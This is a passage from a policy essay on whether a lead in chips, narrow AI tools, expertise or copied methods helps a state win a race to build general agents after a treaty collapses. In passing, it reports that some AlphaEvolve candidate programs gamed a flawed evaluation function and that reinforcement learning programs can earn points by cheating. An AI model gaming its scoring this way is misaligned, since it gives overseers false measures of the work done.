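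A lead in compute carries over fully to running copies of the finished agent. If both states have the same agent, the one with nine times the chips can run about nine times as many copies. The ratio can be even higher if both use the same amount of compute for research. For example, if the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, 8.5 units are left to run American agents and 0.5 to run Chinese ones. This is the 17 to 1 ratio that Parrack gives. JPMorganChase notes that serving millions of users over a model's lifetime can take more compute than building the model did.

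Newer chips may widen the difference further. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. If newer hardware accounts for much of that gap, a state with old chips is further behind in running agents than its total FLOP suggests.

The leader therefore has an advantage even if the defector steals its best model on the day it is ready. Both sides would then have equally capable agents, but the leader could put several on defence for each one the defector used to attack. How much that matters depends on the job. One copy might be enough to design a new weapon, if the agent can do it at all, but more copies would help with searching a country's software for security flaws or running thousands of AI experiments.

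### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*).

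Epoch counted the chips mainly from customs records, which works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in its own comparison of computing clusters as lower bounds.

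Estimates of the American advantage vary widely because they measure different things:

| Measure | US compared with China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres | 1.7 to 1 | JPMorganChase |
| Total AI compute, 2025 | 6 to 1 | RAND |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute, October 2026 | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| New compute in 2026 if the US allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A | Under 4 to 1 | IFP |
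| New compute in 2026 with no American exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 | IFP |

China has plenty of data centres, but too few good chips to put in them. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of the data centres may be idle.

In IFP's two scenarios, which cover the same countries in the same year, a decision about exports changes the ratio by a factor of about eight. Actual policy falls somewhere between them. The US now allows sales of the H200, while the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, has held back large-scale imports. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

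A lagging state could easily build up its own compute under a treaty. The Scher draft presumes that members will approve chip sales to each other, so such a state could spend ten years legally buying chips for medicine and weather forecasting and still have them when it defected. That could reduce the leader's advantage more than any difficulty the leader has in using its narrow tools to build general agents.

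Money would still limit how far the lagging state could catch up. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made one of the strongest public arguments that compute decides this kind of competition. It is an interested party, because the policies it recommends would make it harder for its Chinese competitors to get chips or learn from American models.

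The argument starts from the claim that most past gains in AI came from using more compute. Better algorithms matter too, but finding them takes experiments, which also need compute. As models take over more of the research, the developer with the most compute can run more of them, so an early advantage in chips grows into an advantage in methods and then into better models. Anthropic therefore thinks better algorithms help a developer get more out of its chips but can't make up for having too few.

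*2028* then describes two futures. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, and blocks distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China doesn't have comparable models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, these loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

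Some of the evidence is well supported. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's production of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch estimates less than 4% in 2026, perhaps falling to 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China would be "huge, really huge", though a prospective buyer has a reason to say so. The figure of 12 to 24 months is much weaker, because Anthropic gives no calculation for it.

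The United States has seven to nine times China's compute, yet its best models are only months ahead, which seems to count against the argument. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation. Extra compute may also add less and less capability, and both explanations could be partly right. Chinese labs also have the advantage of following American ones. A defector that started first would have no new American agents to distil, so it might depend on its own compute more than Chinese labs do today.

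The paper concerns countries already racing to build general models and does not consider narrow tools. It supports the view that a lead in chips carries over well into a lead in building general agents, but it does not support the claim that a state with the best narrow tools has the most chips.

### How long the gap would last

A defector that starts with too few chips can build more data centres. Using Epoch's data, Finke reports that the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about 4 months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that treaty members be able to leave at four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead of an outsider that has bought chips and begun to build.

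In the earlier example, the leader has 100,000 chips and the defector has 10,000. If both begin the same run on the same day, the leader finishes on day 29 and the defector around day 289. If the defector adds 90,000 chips after four months and moves the run to the larger cluster, it finishes around day 139, when the leader has already had its agents for more than three months. A site that takes twelve months would come too late for this run, though it would help with experiments and with running agents afterwards.

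A defector could do better by finishing the site before breaking the treaty, perhaps presenting it as a weather forecasting centre. China might also be able to skip most of the construction by putting chips into idle data centres.

Chips are harder to get quickly than buildings. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes chip production as the binding constraint on new AI compute, because new factories take years to build. China also lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips, and analysts at JPMorgan expect a Chinese company to take at least ten years to challenge ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A compute gap could therefore last four months to a year if the defector already has chips in storage or a willing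 seller, and many years if it has to make its own.

The leader also has to keep buying chips to maintain its lead. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the leader stopped adding chips while the lagging state's stock grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, a ninefold lead would disappear in less than two years. China probably couldn't grow that fast without imports, but a treaty that froze the leader's stock and left others free to expand would badly weaken the leader's position.

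### Doing more with fewer chips

Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. The difference in size doesn't mean training it took 90 times less compute, and a small model can match a large one on several tests but be worse at many other things. Still, a defector years from now could probably build models as capable as today's best with far fewer chips than the original developers used. Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI even under a limit on training compute.

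Suppose new methods cut the compute needed to build the agent by a factor of ten. The defector's 10,000 chips now finish in 29 days and the leader's 100,000 in 3, so the gap falls from 260 days to 26. If the first good agents decide the contest, or if the defector only needs agents good enough to deter an attack, the leader has lost most of its compute advantage.

But the leader can use the new methods too. It could spend the same 29 days on a run ten times as large, and if agents also need less compute to run, both sides can run more copies but the ratio between them stays the same. Efficiency gains therefore help a defector reach a fixed level of capability but don't help it keep up with a leader that goes further. The lagging state's bet looks better the sooner extra capability stops mattering, but nobody knows at what level that happens.

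### What a treaty would do to the leader's stock

Under the Scher draft, inspectors would know where most of the leader's chips were. Monitoring would stop the leader from preparing in secret, but the chips would stay in large groups, and if they were well networked, the leader could begin a training run soon after the agreement collapsed. A treaty that split large clusters into small, unconnected ones would delay training longer, because the leader would first have to move or reconnect the hardware. The leader could run any agents it already had much sooner than it could start training new ones.

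Finke also describes proposals in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. A defector and the leader could then switch off each other's chips. The side with more chips outside the system's control might win, which favours a state that had planned its breach.

Hiding enough chips is plausible. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A quarter of those would be enough for the 29-day run in the example. Getting chips past American export officials is probably easier than running 100,000 of them for a month without foreign inspectors noticing the electricity use, but the leader still couldn't be sure how large its advantage was.

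A treaty might also shrink the leader's stock of chips without regulating them. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch, and investors expect much of the return to come from more capable general models. If an agreement banned those models, companies would probably buy fewer chips. Narrow tools and existing chatbots would sustain some demand, but perhaps not enough for companies to replace all their aging chips.

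### Leading in tools with few chips

Many excellent tools need hardly any compute to train. Google DeepMind reported training GraphCast, its weather model, on 32 of Google's chips in about four weeks. BloombergGPT took 650,000 chip-hours, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, even on faster chips. A state with good scientists, good data and a few hundred chips could build the best tools in several fields and still be unable to train a general agent. Europe, which has 5% of the world's infrastructure, could plausibly build the best tools in medicine or industrial design.

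Running narrow AI tools can take more hardware than training them. Analysing video from millions of cameras, or testing billions of molecules, takes many chips. Those in data centres can be converted to building general agents, unlike most of those inside cameras. A lead in tools is therefore weak evidence of a lead in compute, and a government deciding whether to defect would have to count its rival's data-centre chips directly.

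Comparing states by their narrow AI tools might even favour the one with less compute. China was ahead in face recognition for years, though the United States has at least seven times its compute. China would be the leader under a treaty in which surveillance tools mattered most, but if the American government broke it, the United States would start the race to build general agents with most of the world's chips.

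## Do narrow tools speed up the research that builds general agents?

Tools could also help a leader build general agents indirectly, by speeding up AI research. The leader would then find better training methods sooner than its rival and get more out of every chip. Drexler's forecast, in which AI services came before general agents, relied on tools speeding up research in this way.

### Which tools help with which steps

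Turning an idea about training into a better model takes several kinds of work:

| Step | What it involves | Narrow tools that help |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Deciding what to try next | Few, such as programs that search through network designs |
| Code | Writing software for training and testing | Code completion, bug finders |
| Experiments | Training small models and comparing them | Programs that tune settings or share out chips |
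| Low-level software | Making each operation run fast on a chip | Code optimisers |
| Chip design | Arranging the circuits of the next chip | Layout programs |
| Data preparation | Collecting, cleaning and labelling material | Filters, speech recognisers, text scanners |

Protein predictors, face recognisers and weather models don't help with any of these steps. A code optimiser helps with several, because faster low-level software shortens the experiments, the data preparation and the final training run.

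Even ordinary tools can help prepare training data. In 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had used its speech recogniser, Whisper, to turn more than a million hours of YouTube videos into training text for GPT-4. A tools-only agreement would almost certainly allow speech recognition. But OpenAI had already published Whisper, so anyone with the videos and enough chips could have done the same.

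### AlphaEvolve

The best measurements of what a research tool can do come from AlphaEvolve, a system for improving computer programs that Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describe how people use it, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection:

1. The user describes the problem, and supplies a simple program that solves it badly and an evaluation function that gives any program a score.
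2. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and rewrites parts of them.
3. The evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve can't change, scores the new versions.
4. The best versions go into the next round. A search can run for several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

Google DeepMind has used AI to improve its own computing systems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists the targets as data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiled code and the kernels that multiply a neural network's matrices. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that one new kernel ran 23% faster than the old one, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

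The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel accounted for only a small part of training time. Running 23% faster cuts the kernel's own time by about 19%, so for the total to fall by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time. In the earlier example of a 29-day training run, a 1% saving would mean finishing the agent about seven hours sooner.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. This saves Google a lot of money, but for a state with 100,000 chips it would be equivalent to owning 700 more, which a lagging state could buy. The bigger saving may have been in engineers' time, since kernel work that used to take months took days.

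Other companies have since built similar systems. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's system made one group of operations run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to improve kernels. In early 2026, this model achieved a higher average speed-up on KernelBench, a standard test, than the leading general models Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did in the same search procedure.

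These systems work well on kernels because a computer can check a kernel's answer and measure its speed within seconds. Testing a new way of training agents might take weeks of chip time, and the search needs thousands of tests. The score also has to be hard to cheat. Bäuerle and colleagues report that some candidate programs got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data, which the evaluation function mishandled.

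The user also has to know what to ask for. AlphaEvolve can do much of the optimisation, but people still supply many of the ideas. Google DeepMind's experts spent many months learning to frame problems for it. When looking for arrangements of spheres in many dimensions, for example, they got better results by asking it to improve a search program than by asking for the arrangement itself. Bäuerle and colleagues also studied 11 outside mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months and kept revising their goals as they went.

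AlphaEvolve is also only partly narrow, because the language models that rewrite the programs are general. The Scher draft might let Google keep an existing model for this purpose, but it would presumably forbid using the model to improve the training of new general models. Inspectors would struggle to enforce that rule for kernels, because a company could legally develop a kernel to speed up a large weather model and later use it for a general agent.

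### Chip layout

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in 2021 by a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, describes a narrow tool that arranges the parts of a chip. The program uses reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo did, to learn where to place large blocks of circuitry. The team reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google now calls the program AlphaChip and has used it on several generations of its AI chips.

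Other chip designers doubted the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) because Google had not released all of it. They found that commercial software usually did better, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that this test skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chip designs, and used far less computing power. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated the complaints and did not retract it. The critics still object that outsiders can't test the program on Google's own chip designs, which are secret.

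Even if Google's figures are right, AlphaChip would do little for a leader in the months after a defection. It shortened the wiring in the blocks it placed on Trillium, the chip Google announced in 2024, by about 6% compared with human layouts. Shorter wires save some power and time, but layout is only one stage of designing a chip, and a new design takes years to reach data centres in large numbers. Any benefit from past use is already in the chips the leader owns, so a government that counted both the chips and AlphaChip would count the same advantage twice. The Scher draft also restricts research on faster AI chips, so the leader might have to stop using AlphaChip to design them while the treaty is in force.

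### How bottlenecks shrink a lead

The steps that a tool doesn't help with limit how much it can speed up the whole project. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and writing code accounts for 40 of them. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts those 40 days to 4. The other 60 days stay as they were, so the project takes 64 days and runs 1.56 times as fast:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56

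Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67.

By the same arithmetic, a better tool adds little when both states already have a good one. If the lagging state's tool makes coding 10 times faster and the leader's makes it 100 times faster, their projects take 64 days and 60.4 days, a difference of less than four days.

This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may do more of whatever has become faster. A team could test ten versions of an idea in code instead of taking a week to choose one. Economists often represent this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which making a share β of the work M times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of M^β. If research works this way, the lagging state's tool in the example would speed it up by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and the leader's by 100^0.4, or about 6.3,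 so a lead in coding tools would matter a great deal.

In a 2026 note on the website of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Thomas Kwa estimated how much a rise in code output increases researchers' productivity. He considers an eightfold rise at Anthropic and supposes that coding used to take half of researchers' time. If the other half had been a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, so people must have changed how they worked. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, researchers would then be 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as productive. The estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

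Others at METR disagree with Kwa, whose estimate assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old. One reader replied that faster coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. The right estimate is probably between those of the two models. Kwa's model is a better fit for research ideas that a team can check quickly in code, and the strict model is a better fit for long training runs.

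### From slower programmers to faster ones

In early 2025, AI coding tools did not seem to help experienced programmers. METR (2025) ran a trial with open-source developers working on their own projects, and randomized whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed up the work. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers, though both results were compatible with no effect.

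METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. The 2025 result still shows that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable, but it is very weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

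### Whole laboratories

METR has since studied a whole company, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It examined data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

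*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that unreleased models raise it from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9. A rival that could see only public models would therefore underestimate how fast the company was moving.

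METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. If Tadepalli is right, a leader with many chips could get part of the acceleration without any AI researchers, by giving its human researchers more compute.

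Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute.

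Claude has also begun to help with ideas, the step where narrow tools help least. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its latest model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the laboratory's own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above that trend. Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more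 compute and organisational investment.

A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links recursive self-improvement to the faster releases.

An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the two statements could both be true. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so a laboratory may need increasing help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. A company can also release models more often without making more progress each year. Even so, the report suggests that excellent general models do not guarantee an acceleration like Anthropic's.

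### What would remain under a tools-only agreement

The large gains all came from general models working as agents. Claude can write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, so it speeds up several steps at once and leaves fewer bottlenecks. A tools-only agreement would forbid or limit such agents, so the acceleration at Anthropic does not show that a leader in narrow tools would do research faster.

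Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a way to estimate how far short a narrow tool would fall. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling:

1. Progress comes from using more compute in training and from finding better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra widens the range in the first step to between 2 and 3, to allow for uncertainty, and gets 4 to 9 times.
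3. Ideas also get harder to find, which pushes the figure needed today to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The first step implies that better methods normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress. We can use that share, and the square root in place of the square, to run the calculation forwards for less powerful help:

| Help for researchers | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of new methods | Speed-up of overall progress |
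|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow tool that makes 40% of their work ten times faster | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.13 to 1.17 |
| Coding agents, on Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate | 2.83 | 1.68 | 1.34 to 1.45 |
| General agents at Anthropic, on Cotra's estimate before ideas get harder | 4 to 9 | 2 to 3 | About 2 |

These figures are rough, and the first row is generous, since few narrow tools come close to making 40% of AI research ten times faster. A state with such a tool would need about ten and a half months to make the progress that a state without one would make in a year. The lagging state would probably have a similar tool, which would cut the leader's gain to days or weeks.

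Coding agents would matter more. With them, a state would make a year's progress in eight to nine months, even with no help on other steps. Whether the leader had them would depend on the treaty. Aguirre's scheme might permit them. If it did, years of competition to build better coding agents would directly improve the leader's ability to do AI research. The lagging state could reduce that advantage by using the best openly released coding agent, if it was nearly as good as the leader's.

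A treaty signed in late 2026 would also have to deal with the agents that already exist. If companies kept copies of them, the state where the best copies were stored could put them back to work on AI research the day the agreement collapsed. That speed-up would come from general models built before the treaty, and the state that had them might not be the one with the best narrow tools.

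## Do expertise and copied methods favour the leader or the lagging state?

Stored models and spare chips are of little use without people who know how to train a general agent. A leader in narrow tools employs many AI engineers, and some of their skills would carry over to general agents. But a lagging state can hire experts and copy other people's work. Copying would probably bring a defector close to the level that general models had reached when states signed the treaty. After that it would have nobody to copy, and its progress would depend on its own researchers and chips.

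### Which skills carry over

| Skill | What building narrow tools teaches | What a general agent also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Running large training jobs | Keeping thousands of chips working together, if the tool is big enough to need them | Little except greater scale |
| Data engineering | Removing duplicates, errors and wrong labels | Judging text on every subject and deciding how much of each to include |
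| Reinforcement learning | Keeping training stable and noticing when a program earns points by cheating | Scoring work that has no single right answer |
| Evaluation | Keeping test questions out of the training data | Testing jobs that take hours and can succeed in many ways |
| Knowledge of one field | Protein chemistry, camera optics or radiology | Very little of that knowledge |

Skill in running large training jobs carries over best from narrow tools to general agents. Chips break often in these jobs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's training run on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. Engineers have to save the model's progress regularly, find the faulty part and restart, as they would for a very large weather model. But many excellent narrow tools don't need such a large cluster. A team that had only built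 GraphCast, a weather model trained on 32 chips, would have had little practice at handling these failures.

Expertise in narrow tools helps least with judgements about breadth. Developers of general models have to decide how much law, chemistry and programming to put in the training text, and how to teach a model to write code without making it worse at following instructions. A team that predicts protein shapes never has to make these choices. Developers learn to make them by training many small general models and comparing the results.

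People can still move from building narrow AI tools to building general models. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* reports June 2024 results from a Chinese-language benchmark on which a model from SenseTime, the face-recognition company, scored 76, level with DeepSeek's model and five points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yan Junjie, who founded the language-model company MiniMax, had been a vice president at SenseTime. But China's four leading generative AI start-ups at the time, including MiniMax, all had founders who were Tsinghua University faculty or alumni, so a strong university may have mattered more than a strong vision industry.

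The number of tool engineers also matters less than it seems. If Scher and colleagues are right that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the top AI companies, a lagging state with a few hundred such people could be better placed to build general agents than a leader with 50,000 engineers who have only built medical software.

### Knowledge that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but can't fully write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

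AI papers similarly describe the design that worked, but usually not the dozens that failed or the early signs that a training run was going wrong. An opinion article in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argues that Chinese researchers who trained at American universities took "the tacit art of doing research" home. As with jet engines, this know-how matters much more for training a new model than for running or adapting a downloaded one.

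Even written knowledge is useful only to people who can understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Doing research therefore helps a firm use other people's discoveries as well as make its own. They warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to see what it is missing, and so never resume investing.

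The fastest imitations in AI fit this account. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information to work from. They worked in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had been predicting protein shapes for more than twenty years. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, but they were already training language models when o1 appeared.

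A lagging state that had never trained a general model could collect every paper published before the treaty and still struggle to use them. It could avoid this quite cheaply by having a small team train models regularly. The Scher draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unmonitored, enough to train a model with a billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. Such a model would be weak by 2026 standards, but training it would take the team through most of the steps of building a large one. The draft bans research into better general methods, but stopping universities from teaching the old ones would be hard.

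### Where the researchers are

One way to count top AI researchers is to trace who wrote the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives results for 2019 and 2022, and The Economist repeated the exercise for 2025 with almost 4,000 authors.

| Conference | Authors working at American institutions | Authors working at Chinese institutions |
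|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% |

Half of the 2025 authors took their first degree in China. Among authors with a Chinese first degree, the share working in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025.

The conference count probably makes China look stronger than it is. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to get promoted, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive companies. Stanford HAI finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, although the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

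Most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later. Ten, including Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had moved to Chinese institutions.

Pay is probably part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. A tools-only agreement could make the United States less attractive to researchers, because American companies would have less reason to compete for people who know how to train general models. If some of those people then went home, the agreement would spread the leader's expertise.

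DeepSeek is the usual example of a team trained within China. Johnston and Zegart (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution, examined the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had done so. The 80 authors who had an American affiliation at some point were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China.

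The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree, yet the people at the centre of DeepSeek's work seem to have had more foreign experience than their colleagues. Both findings can be true, because a researcher can work at or visit a foreign university without taking a degree there, and R1's core contributors are not the same group as the researchers named on all seven papers. A large country can evidently train most of a frontier team at home.

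None of this has much to do with who makes the best narrow tools. In 2019 China had some of the world's leading face-recognition companies but only 11% of the conference's authors. A government considering defection would learn more by finding out where the people who have trained large general models now work.

### How far behind the copiers are

A lagging state that downloads the best open model gets one that is a few months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score on a broad index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar comparisons, including one for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI also tracks the gap between American and Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models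 on Cyber?* makes a separate cybersecurity comparison.

| Comparison | Lag | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model and best public closed model | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Best American open model and best public closed model | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
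| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 2026 | AISI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |

The first figure depends heavily on the day it is measured. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and the lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 only because no better open model had appeared.

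The real lag is probably longer than most of these figures, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

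In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, because a model can catch up in general ability and still be worse at hacking. The best open model for cybersecurity in October was Chinese, and Epoch AI's estimate of its lag is at the low end of Amodei's range.

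A model that is six months behind can still do a lot of damage. The same Chinese model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A lagging state that only wanted agents good enough to deter its rival might be satisfied with a model like this.

### How copying closes a gap

The knowledge that something works is the easiest thing to copy. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason at length, other companies knew the effort was worth making. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses, very roughly, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much.

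This kind of copying takes time. A company that learned a rival's new method on the day of release might still need a three-month training run to use it, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. Copying also doesn't replace most of the trial and error. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they are following others. Larger companies can also copy their smaller rivals' discoveries.

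Open models let a follower skip the most expensive stage of training, as Cursor did when it built its programming system on one of Moonshot's models. They help a lagging state catch up with where the field was a few months ago, but they don't give it anything the leader lacks, because everyone can download them, including the leader.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders, and it can take little data. About 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2, are enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model.

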